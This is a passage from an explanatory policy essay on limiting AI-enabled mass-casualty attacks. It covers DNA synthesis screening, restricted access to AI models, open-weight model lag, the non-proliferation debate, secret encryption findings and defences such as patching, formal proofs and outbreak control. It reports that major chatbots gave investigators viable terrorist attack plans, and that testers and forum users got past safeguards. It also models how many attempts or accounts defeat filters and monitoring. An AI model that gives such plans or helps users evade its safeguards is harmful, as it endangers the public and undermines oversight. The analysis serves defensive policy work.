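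Companies that don't join a voluntary standard save the cost of checking and can deliver faster, so they may take business from those that do. For this reason, responsible companies have repeatedly asked governments to make checks mandatory.

How much harm non-member companies do depends on whether attackers can find them. Suppose, for illustration, that screening catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders wherever companies use it, and that half the attackers it catches give up or are arrested while the rest try another company at random. If b is the chance that an order is caught, an attacker's chance S of eventually succeeding satisfies S = (1 − b) + (b/2) × S, so S = (1 − b) / (1 − b/2).

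| Companies that screen | Attacker chooses at random | Attacker knows who doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 100% |
| 20% | 90% | 100% |
| 50% | 71% | 100% |
| 80% | 44% | 100% |
| 100% | 18% | 18% |

Raising screening coverage from 10 to 20 per cent barely helps, but each further increase helps more. IFP found the same pattern in a more detailed model and set a target of 80 per cent. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helped police recover stolen cars. Car thefts fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2 per cent of cars had the transmitters, because thieves couldn't tell which cars had them.

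That comparison is probably too optimistic for the apocalyptic residual, who by definition care little about punishment. But an investigation can still stop them before they attack, so reporting a refused order may matter as much as refusing it.

The last column of the table explains why the IFP authors oppose public lists of companies that screen. Yet the new American policy depends on such a list. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, notes that the health department will publish the names of approved suppliers because grant holders need to know where they may buy. A company missing from the list might still screen, but the list makes it easier for a malicious buyer to find one that doesn't. A law requiring every seller to screen would largely remove the conflict.

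Even if every company follows a shared standard, they can miss a dangerous order that is split among them, because each sees only its own part. The purpose of a short piece of DNA is also harder to identify than that of a whole gene, and up to five times as many companies make short pieces as make gene-length DNA. Companies could pool their records in a clearing house, and early work on one has begun. It would have some of the drawbacks of a single authority, since whoever ran it could see what a large part of the world's biologists were working on.

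Benchtop synthesisers print DNA in the user's own laboratory, much as a 3D printer makes a gun part at home, so the user doesn't have to order each piece from a seller. The new American policy requires these machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gronvall points out that the policy covers only new machines, and that manufacturers are encouraged but not obliged to buy back old ones. Few laboratories own a benchtop synthesiser so far, and today's models make only fairly short pieces of DNA. Governments therefore still have time to get the controls built in, though it is too late to do this with 3D printers.

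## Restricting access to AI models and dangerous findings

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can still control how the model is used after selling access, whereas a drone maker has little control over what a drone carries once it is sold. The table lists the AI company's main options from mildest to strictest.

| Measure | Whom it stops | Cost to honest users | How failure would show |
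|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Novices who ask directly | Blocked questions about biology, chemistry and security | Testers get dangerous answers |
| Account monitoring | People who keep asking from one account | Less privacy, mistaken bans | Banned users return under new names |
| Identity checks | People who fear arrest | Paperwork, and exclusion of people without accepted documents | Attackers turn up using other people's accounts |
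| Tiered access | Anyone without a recognised institution | Small firms and independent researchers get the restricted version | An approved user, or someone with that user's login, misuses the model |
| Delayed release | Everyone outside the company, for some months | A longer wait for a better tool | A rival's equal arrives before defences are ready |
| Withholding | Everyone outside the company | No access at all | Thieves copy the model, or a rival releases an equal |

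### Filters, accounts and names

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add automatic filters, but testers still get past them. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed a safety test by Tech Against Terrorism, the non-profit whose work Bergen cited. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) recounts that the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks, including mass-casualty bombings and strikes on the electrical grid.

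Nobody tried to carry out these plans, and a trained investigator may be better at getting them than a would-be killer. The forum users whom Hughes and colleagues studied complained that their ways around safeguards soon stopped working. A filter that a determined tester can get past can still stop most casual users. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* argues for judging developers mainly on these safeguards, because developers can improve them between releases.

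Filters work much better when the company also monitors accounts. Suppose a filter has a 95 per cent chance of blocking each dangerous request, independently of the others. Someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. If the company closes the account after three blocked requests, the chance falls to 14 per cent. With ten accounts, it rises to 79 per cent, so the company also needs to know who is opening them. A project that needs months of help is harder to hide than a single question, which makes monitoring more useful against the kind of attacker Amodei describes.

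Monitoring mostly affects honest users, because there are so many of them. If 100 million people use a model and 100 of them are planning an attack, a monitor that catches 95 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags one honest user in 1,000 will flag 95 planners and about 100,000 honest people. The company can't sensibly ban everyone flagged, so its staff or another AI must read their conversations.

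Identity checks deter people who worry about getting caught, but the apocalyptic residual is by definition made up of people who don't. The checks also fail against stolen accounts, such as those the French-speaking hacktivist used for a month, and against insiders such as a government anthrax researcher, who would pass any check of this kind.

### Project Glasswing, Mythos and Fable

Anthropic has tried the stricter measures on one family of models. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave access to about a dozen large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 others that build or maintain critical software. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws in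 their own systems before attackers had a comparable model.

One of the flaws the model found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The model found flaws faster than people could repair them. When Anthropic announced the project, it said that more than 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. For software, repair may be the slowest part of preparing, and a head start in finding flaws helps only to the extent that maintainers can repair them in time.

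A small hospital or a volunteer programmer outside the project benefited only indirectly, when the chosen organisations issued fixes. Keeping the group small didn't make the model secure either. Within weeks, Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders had gained access to it through a supplier's systems.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that forecasters drew opposite conclusions from Anthropic's decision to withhold the model. Those who expected governments to restrict AI systems early took it as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived, while those who expected restrictions later thought voluntary restraint would replace state action.

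Anthropic later moved from withholding to tiered access. Its November 2026 release put one underlying model on sale under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. (The US government had stepped in between these releases, with an export-control order in June that cut off foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5.)

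This arrangement benefits ordinary users, who get the full model for nearly everything they do, but only the safeguards separate the public version from the restricted one. Somebody who defeated them would have something close to Mythos. If a company gave the public a weaker model instead, a failure of its filters would expose less capability.

Restricting access could still prevent many attacks. At the airline rate, 100 million people with the unrestricted version would make about 100 attempts a year, while 100,000 approved users would make about one every ten years. Successful attacks would fall less sharply than attempts, because approved users are more skilled.

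OpenAI has made a similar choice. In September, it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would release the model broadly but limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This would delay those capabilities for everyone else.

### The time limit that open-weight models set

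None of this restricts a person who has removed the safeguards from an open-weight model at home. If the developer discovers a dangerous capability a month after release, it can't recall the copies and can only warn people. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced open-weight models, and that researchers think this is narrowing its gap with the United States.

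How long the stricter measures can work depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese open-weight model it had tested, was about eight months behind the best closed models. Bengio and colleagues give a range of 3 to 12 months, which includes both figures. Part of the difference may come from the tests, since developers can tune a model to do well on familiar benchmarks.

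The lag in one dangerous skill may also differ from the overall lag. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues showed in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that a developer can remove material about biological threats from a model's training data. Their small models kept their general ability and resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing material afterwards. The models could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it in the request. An open-weight developer who did this well could extend the lag in biology while keeping up in other areas, but every developer at that level would have to do the same.

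Suppose the lag for some capability is 9 months and defenders need 15 months to prepare. If they begin when the capability first appears in a closed model, attackers can use an open copy for 6 months before the defences are ready. The table counts months from the capability's first appearance and shows how that exposed period changes.

| Case | Defenders begin | Attackers gain the capability | Defences ready | Exposed period |
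|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | Month 0 | Month 9 | Month 15 | 6 months |
| Evaluators predict the capability 4 months early | Month −4 | Month 9 | Month 11 | 2 months |
| The open copy arrives 3 months later | Month 0 | Month 12 | Month 15 | 3 months |
| Both | Month −4 | Month 12 | Month 11 | None |
| Attackers defeat the closed model's safeguards in month 2 | Month 0 | Month 2 | Month 15 | 13 months |

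If the open copy made a million people able to kill on a large scale, the airline rate would imply about half an attempt during the 6 months. If as many people could get round the closed model's safeguards from month 2, the same rate would imply about 1.1 attempts during the 13 months. A weak filter on a closed model can therefore lead to more attempts than a somewhat shorter lag, because people can misuse the model during the time that the lag was supposed to provide.

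Defenders often start after month 0. Companies test models before they announce them, so a developer may know about a capability months before hospitals or power companies do. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports. Some of the signatories sell security services and would gain from the alarm. Even so, an organisation that started preparing only when it read the letter had already lost part of its adaptation buffer.

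### Keep the capability scarce, or use the time?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make the best-known case for non-proliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that rival states can restrain each other with threats, but that terrorists and small pariah states are too unpredictable to restrain this way, so governments have to limit what they can do. They propose controlling the chips that run AI, protecting model weights against theft, and adding safeguards to the models.

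Hendrycks and colleagues' most detailed plan is for advanced AI chips, which they would treat much like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence naming the chips and the recipient, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. A chip could also estimate its location from the time signals take to reach it, and shut down if it had been smuggled across a border. It might need regular permission to keep running. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that such features would reduce smuggling but not end it.

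They focus on chips because chips are physical objects and computing power predicts performance, with a correlation above 95 per cent. They point out that the United States worked with the Soviet Union and China on weapons controls out of self-preservation, and expect the same motive to bring China into an agreement on chips.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner agrees that AI could make mass attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, that society isn't ready and that one successful attack could be catastrophic. But she disagrees that governments should respond by trying to keep the capability scarce indefinitely.

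Her argument depends on what the controls are meant to do. A government can follow the most advanced systems by watching the few data centres able to train them. But preventing one particular capability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, gets harder as that capability becomes cheaper to reproduce each year. Toner says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. If the cost of reproducing a capability fell by two-thirds each year, one that cost $1 billion at first would cost about $4 million after five years and $17,000 after ten.

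She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking in the same way. Inspectors could begin with enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would grow more invasive and less effective. The correlation that Hendrycks and colleagues cite doesn't rule out this problem, because more computing power can make models better even while the amount needed for any given level of performance keeps falling.

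Supporters of non-proliferation can best reply that preparation may take too long. Defending against a contagious pathogen could take years of building and stockpiling, and a single successful attack during that time might kill millions. Toner concedes much of this. She thinks very fast progress could overwhelm any attempt to adapt, and a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation far more dangerous. Controlling chips could also remain useful after a model has leaked, because an attacker would still need many chips to run thousands of copies at once.

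Toner can answer that her plan already includes delay. She supports keeping the most advanced models private for a while and holding back open equivalents, as long as people use the time to prepare. She also wants better forecasts of dangerous capabilities, which would let defenders start earlier. She objects to controls with no end date, which would require increasingly close supervision of ordinary computer owners. If such controls failed after ten years, a society that had relied on them would have few other defences.

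The two positions therefore differ less over the next year or two than over the following decade. Toner reports that many supporters of non-proliferation, when pressed, turn out to want only a delay of a year or two. For that period, both sides have reason to protect model weights and slow the open release of the most dangerous capabilities. Her case looks stronger for the long run, because nobody has explained how to keep a steadily cheaper capability scarce without intrusive enforcement. It is weakest in biology, where defences take longest to build.

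### Predicting the first major attack

Stephen Casper and his co-authors tried to anticipate how these restrictions might fail by conducting a pre-mortem, in which people imagine that a disaster has already happened and ask what led to it. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by the Belfer Center in October 2026, traces how particular mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that later events could prove wrong.

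In an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper counts a terrorist incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some AI laws use the same thresholds. He predicts that the cause of a very large AI-enabled incident will probably be either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight model.

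An attack through a well-safeguarded closed model would count against that prediction. The attacker could, for example, be a malicious approved user or someone who stole an approved user's login. But almost any safeguard will look poor after 50 deaths, so a fair test of the prediction would require someone to grade the safeguards of each leading model now, before anyone knows which one an attacker will use.

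The damage threshold also needs care, because an attack could meet it while revealing little about people who want to kill. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which Western governments blamed on Russia, cost about $10 billion by a White House estimate but is not known to have killed anyone. A similar attack by terrorists using AI would qualify as major.

The pre-mortem doesn't cover conventional attacks, so terrorists could also use AI to kill many people without meeting the definition. Former members of Boko Haram told Juelich, one of the pre-mortem's co-authors, that the group had begun using AI years earlier. If AI made such a group's bombings and raids somewhat deadlier, the deaths could exceed 50 without people recognising any single event as the first AI-enabled attack. Investigators would have to ask captured members what they had used the models for.

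### Secret weaknesses in encryption

A developer can also limit what it tells others about a discovery. In Bostrom's story, Szilard can't persuade physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. AI companies faced a milder version of this problem in December 2026, after their models found weaknesses in encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly describes two results that researchers found with Mythos Preview in July. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected systems in use, so publishing them put no one at immediate risk.

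Publication also let outsiders check the work. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack on a weaker version of HAWK runs in a few hours, so anyone can test the code. The AES result is harder to verify. Even a computer-checked proof may need human experts to confirm that it proves the right statement. When a company keeps a finding secret, fewer experts can check it, and a mistake could set off an expensive false alarm.

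The later discoveries concerned some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in it while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

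The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that rely on different mathematics. They now plan to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

Accounts of the government's role conflict. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this research and that it is unclear whether all of them did. He also reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. In *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, Barrett (2026) reports that the National Security Agency has since disputed reports that it requested a pause. The companies' statement did not mention a pause.

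Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, objects to slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure and giving defenders time to respond, but argues that cryptography became strong because researchers kept attacking it in the open, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on that.

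The discoveries support her. If two companies found weaknesses separately within months, a third may well do so, especially now that the companies have told everyone there is something to find. A pause would give thieves less to steal, but it would also leave defenders knowing less about which systems to replace first. The companies' secrecy has a clearer purpose, which is to give people time to install replacements that already exist. But that may take much longer than the secret lasts. A 2022 US target gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish the change, while open-weight models are at most about a year behind the leading closed models.

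Goldwasser's reasoning is less convincing for biology. If a researcher finds a way for a virus to evade people's immune systems, nobody can replace those immune systems the way a bank can replace its encryption. The case for not doing the research at all is stronger when a finding would help attackers immediately but a defence would take many years.

It would be hard to tell whether secrecy about how to break encryption had failed. Someone who could read other people's messages would have good reason to hide it, and could also decrypt messages recorded years earlier. A government that waited for proof of an attack before replacing its systems would be too late to protect the messages it had already sent.

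## Building defences against attackers nobody has identified

Keeping a dangerous capability from most people gives defenders time, but that helps only if someone uses the time to build defences. A patched server or a well-ventilated hospital resists an attack even if its owner doesn't know who the attackers are. Attackers also improve, so before paying for a defence, an assessor should ask whether it will catch up with them as both sides get more money and better tools.

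### When more effort helps the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, compare the problem to building a wall along a border. If the wall covers half the border, an invader goes round it. If it covers the whole border, the invader has to break through, so the second half of the wall is worth much more than the first. They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, in which more investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender beyond some point.

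They find the same pattern in a simple model of software flaws. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and repairs D. The attacker can use only those the defender missed, which on average number

A × (N − D) / N

The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows | Flaws an attacker must find to expect one usable one |
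|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 19 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 75 | 19 | 4 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 |

If both sides search equally hard, the attacker's supply rises to a quarter of all the flaws and then falls towards zero. The last column matters more here because someone who wants to do damage may need only one way in. Even after the defender has repaired 90 flaws, an attacker with a ninth of the defender's resources can expect to find one that still works. The defender gets most of the benefit only when the search is nearly complete.

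The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws. If developers write flawed code faster than anyone can check it, the defender never comes close to finding every flaw. The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour the defender, since a flaw that both have found is no longer useful to the attacker.

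An attacker can use a flaw for months before the defender finds and repairs it. Defenders therefore benefit from searching first, but only if repairs keep up with discoveries. In Project Glasswing, repairs lagged far behind.

Not every conflict follows this pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that missile defence probably doesn't, while defence against drone swarms might.

### Three chances to limit one attack

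A defender who can't find every flaw can still limit what an attacker does with one. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts such measures by when they take effect. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less worthwhile to attempt, defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy reduces the damage after it succeeds. None of the three depends on stopping the AI capability from spreading.

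A terrorist group might use AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Governments can prevent some attacks by agreeing to prosecute attackers across borders and by detecting intruders early. Grid operators can use AI to find and repair flaws, and they can warn one another about attacks. If the power fails anyway, backup generators keep hospitals running, and engineers who have practised restarting the grid can restore it sooner.

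Suppose that, without preparation, terrorists make ten attempts to cause a blackout in a decade, half of them succeed, and each blackout kills 200 people, for 1,000 deaths in all. Avoidance reduces the attempts to seven, defence cuts the success rate to 20 per cent, and remedy cuts the deaths per blackout to 50, so the total falls to 70. If the attackers then find a way round the defences and half their attempts succeed again, the total rises to 175, still far below 1,000.

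Threats of punishment do little to deter the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would cause mass destruction even if it ruined their own lives. Defences that limit the damage, such as backup generators and repair crews, therefore matter more against them than against ordinary criminals. Generators also help in a storm, so they are easier to justify to a finance minister who doubts that an attack will ever come.

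### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a broader argument for defence in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants society to speed up technologies that make people harder to harm, instead of slowing down or speeding up all technology. He called this approach d/acc, short for defensive accelerationism, and said that the "d" could also stand for decentralisation, democracy or differential development.

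He favours clean air, quick tests and better vaccines against disease. He favours secure software and cryptography against cyberattack, including zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove one fact about themselves, such as their age, without revealing anything else. He likes tools such as Community Notes for countering deception, in which users of a social network add corrections that people of differing views find helpful. He also includes technologies, such as local power generation, that help a community manage if supply lines fail.

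Buterin prefers defences that small groups can run themselves, because a central defender has to decide who counts as an attacker and may abuse that power. An air filter, for example, cleans the air for everyone in the room without anyone having to identify an attacker. He also argues that easily defended places, such as Switzerland, have historically tended to be freer. That evidence is selective, since mountains have also protected many warlords.

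A school can run its own air filters, but it can't make a vaccine or monitor a country's sewage for new viruses. Buterin's preference is therefore most useful for choosing between defences that work about equally well.

The main objection to relying on defence is that protection against some attacks may be unaffordable. If Bostrom's "easy nukes" existed, no city could afford to protect all its streets and buildings from the blast. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, are also doubtful about defence against cheap and powerful weapons. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* considers rapid medical countermeasures, safeguards on AI models and stronger counter-proliferation, and concludes that nobody has yet found a satisfactory answer.

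Buterin seems to accept part of this. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025) he suggested preparing a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency, to give people time to prepare. The objection is decisive for Bostrom's bomb, but it doesn't apply equally to every tool. Affordable defences already exist, at least in part, for software and respiratory disease.

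### PHP in October 2026

PHP, a free programming language, runs about 70 per cent of websites. In 2026 its maintainers had a chance to fix two serious flaws before most attackers knew about them.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes a flaw that PHP's developers had a chance to fix before anyone knew how to exploit it. In 2024, a developer working on another fault noticed that PHP could corrupt its own data if it ran out of memory at the wrong moment. Every repair the security team considered had a serious drawback, such as breaking other people's software, and the team, which decided by consensus, couldn't choose one. Work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation, which pays some of the developers, calls the delay "a structural failure".

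On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which was using AI, reported a way for a stranger to take over a PHP server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. This is only one case, but it fits the suggestion that automated searches lead people to the same flaws. An attacker with similar tools could therefore have found the fault that day too, 71 days before the public could install a fix.

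During those weeks the maintainers quietly gave fixes to the largest web hosts. Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that the flaws mostly stayed secret. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the public fix. Whittaker thinks skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

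The flaws' catalogue numbers leaked on 20 October, two days before the planned release. PHP published its fixes the next day. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that the company's security software, which can block suspicious requests before they reach PHP, stopped one attempt to exploit the flaws more than three hours before the fixes came out. By the end of that Sunday, the company had seen attempts from 1,187 internet addresses.

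Few of the attempts seem to have worked. As of 26 October, SC Media UK knew of no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). A researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers that he had deliberately made easy to attack. Another firm said it had built an attack that worked reliably on ordinary servers, and it kept the code private.

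The head start therefore helped, but it was also lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. If beginners could have exploited them, they might have caused great damage in the day between the leak and the fix.

On 19 November PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, including one left open by an incomplete October repair, according to Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026). Four days later, Arghire's *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026) described another flaw that reopened a similar route of attack. In terms of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, PHP's defenders were still far from finding every flaw.

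AI also gives maintainers more to read. Between July and mid-October, the PHP security team published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were duplicates, invalid or impossible to reproduce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and paid contractors, one of whom must check each report before the team decides on it.

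### Proving that software is safe

Programmers can sometimes prove that a program is free of a whole class of flaws, instead of finding them one at a time. They state a property precisely, such as "this program never reads memory it shouldn't", and write a mathematical proof that it holds for every input the proof covers, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. Another program then checks each step of the proof.

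Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false. Anthropic described the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*.

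These proofs could leave attackers with less to gain from searching for flaws, because no search can find a flaw that cannot exist. They are also unusually easy to trust, because the checker catches a mistaken step whether a person or an AI wrote it.

However, a proof covers only the stated claim. For example, Claude proved that test programs built from one library used with RISC-V, a type of computer chip, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The result doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that run several tasks at once. A proof about memory also can't stop someone from logging in with a stolen password, and it may rely on assumptions about the hardware that turn out to be wrong.

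The 123 libraries are a tiny part of the world's software, and much of the rest is older, larger and harder to describe precisely. It would make sense to start with code that handles data from strangers and that thousands of other programs depend on.

### Slowing an outbreak

There may be no vaccine against a new pathogen, so biological defence relies heavily on measures that work before anyone knows what the pathogen is.

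**Early detection.** Most tests look for a particular germ. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a germ nobody was looking for. If one fragment in ten million came from a new virus, reading a billion fragments would turn up about 100 from that virus. Speed matters because if cases triple every five days, noticing the outbreak ten days sooner means facing a ninth as many.

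The United States has tested volunteers arriving at airports since 2021. In its first months the programme found one variant of the Covid-19 virus 43 days before anyone else in the country reported it. But it was looking for a known virus. Broader sequencing is spreading slowly. In 2024 the British government announced plans to extend it from one London hospital to as many as 30 health service sites, for patients with severe respiratory infections.

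Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps remove or disable airborne germs. In *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (2022), Ewan Eadie and colleagues continuously released bacteria into a room and switched on far-UVC lamps, which appear much safer for skin and eyes than older ultraviolet lamps. The amount of live bacteria in the air fell by 98 per cent within five minutes.

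It is harder to show that ultraviolet lamps reduce illness. During a measles epidemic in 1941, 13 per cent of susceptible children caught the disease in some Philadelphia-area classrooms with lamps, against 54 per cent in classrooms without them. Later school trials were disappointing, probably because children also infected one another elsewhere, such as on school buses. Andrew Shoubridge and colleagues reported in 2025 that an Australian trial in homes for older people found no clear fall in infections on its main measure, though a secondary analysis suggested a modest one.

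ASHRAE, the American association of ventilation engineers, published a standard for controlling airborne infection in 2023. It calls for 20 litres of clean air per second per person in classrooms during periods of high risk. Building owners don't have to follow the standard unless local rules adopt it.

**Protective equipment.** A well-fitting respirator can filter out most airborne particles. Workers can reuse rubber respirators for months, so a hospital needs far fewer of them than disposable ones. In March 2020 American officials said the national stockpile held about 1 per cent of the 3.5 billion masks that a severe pandemic might require in a year.

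The best large trial of masks took place in Bangladeshi villages during the Covid-19 pandemic. Jason Abaluck and colleagues (2022) reported that a campaign raised the share of people wearing masks properly from 13 to 42 per cent, and that confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9 per cent. Most people still weren't wearing masks properly, and few had anything as good as a respirator, so the trial provides little evidence about what full use of better equipment could achieve.

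**Fast vaccines.** Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genome, but the first fully tested vaccine was not authorised until 326 days after the genome was published. Trials and manufacturing took most of that time. CEPI, an international body that funds vaccines, wants to cut the wait to 100 days by preparing designs, trial sites and factories in advance. Progress also depends on politics. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines such as Moderna's.

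If each case infects three others and each round of infection takes five days, an outbreak can grow enormously in 100 days, so other measures have to hold it back until the vaccine arrives. Suppose one measure, perhaps cleaner air, cuts transmission by 45 per cent, and another, perhaps respirators, independently cuts what remains by 45 per cent. Each case then infects 3 × 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.91 others, and the outbreak shrinks.

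| Measures in place | Infections caused by each case | New infections after 100 days, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Growth slows earlier, as people become immune |
| One | 1.65 | About 2.2 million |
| Both | 0.91 | About 14 |

With both measures, the outbreak would infect about 1,100 people in total. Neither measure could stop it alone, so an official who judged them separately might reject both.

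The example uses an optimistic size for each effect, since neither the Bangladeshi nor the Australian trial found an effect close to 45 per cent. It also assumes that the measures are in place everywhere the disease spreads. If a fifth of transmission happened in places without either measure, each case would infect 1.33 others and the outbreak would grow. For it to shrink, the two measures would have to cover about 96 per cent of transmission.

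### Who stays exposed, and who pays

Defences rarely reach everyone, and the gaps tend to be where there is little money or few specialists. InfoQ reports that the big web hosts received PHP's fixes early, while many smaller operators spent the day of the public release working out whether they used PHP. About three in four PHP services that reveal their version run version 8.1 or older, according to *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619* (Cran, 2026). PHP's maintainers no longer fix these versions, as Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes, though some other software suppliers do.

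Small firms often keep old software because upgrading might break a website that nobody on staff knows how to fix. Upgrading is even harder for hospitals, because an expensive scanner may depend on software that its manufacturer no longer updates, and they can't close for a week to replace it.

Poor countries waited longest for Covid-19 vaccines. By the end of 2021, fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that meeting the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40 per cent of people in every country by then would have prevented about 600,000 more deaths. Richer countries also have a selfish reason to want wider vaccination, because an outbreak that continues anywhere can return to them.

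Markets underfund this kind of protection because whoever pays for it gets only part of the benefit. Suppose better ventilation costs a hospital $1 million, saves it $600,000 by reducing staff illness and saves everyone else $2 million by preventing infections outside. Society would benefit overall, but the hospital would lose $400,000. A subsidy of a little over $400,000 would make the investment worthwhile for the hospital.

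Free software has the same problem, since companies can depend on PHP without contributing to it. The PHP Foundation received $730,534 in 2025. Bergmann (2026) points out in *Digital Sovereignty Is Written in PHP* that Germany has budgeted €108 million over four years for a single government website system built with PHP.

Governments also struggle to win credit for preventing a disaster. Generous and colleagues note a deep reluctance to spend on threats that may never materialise. Governments can partly overcome this reluctance by promising to buy a product before it exists, as the United States did with Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, or by choosing defences with everyday benefits. Cleaner air, for example, would prevent some flu and colds every winter even if nobody released a pathogen.

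Funding has to cover fixing flaws as well as finding them. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for the audit that led to the first sign of PHP's memory problem in 2024. The fix then stalled because it lacked both an agreed decision and developers with enough time to work on it.

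## Testing whether a response centralises power

Air filters and software patches protect people without anyone having to decide who the attackers are. But no city could afford to protect itself against the easily made nuclear bomb that Bostrom imagines, and a government facing such a weapon might conclude that it had to watch everybody. Milder measures also give somebody the power to decide who may use a technology. An assessor therefore has to judge how much power each measure concentrates and whether the danger justifies it.

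### The case for watching everyone

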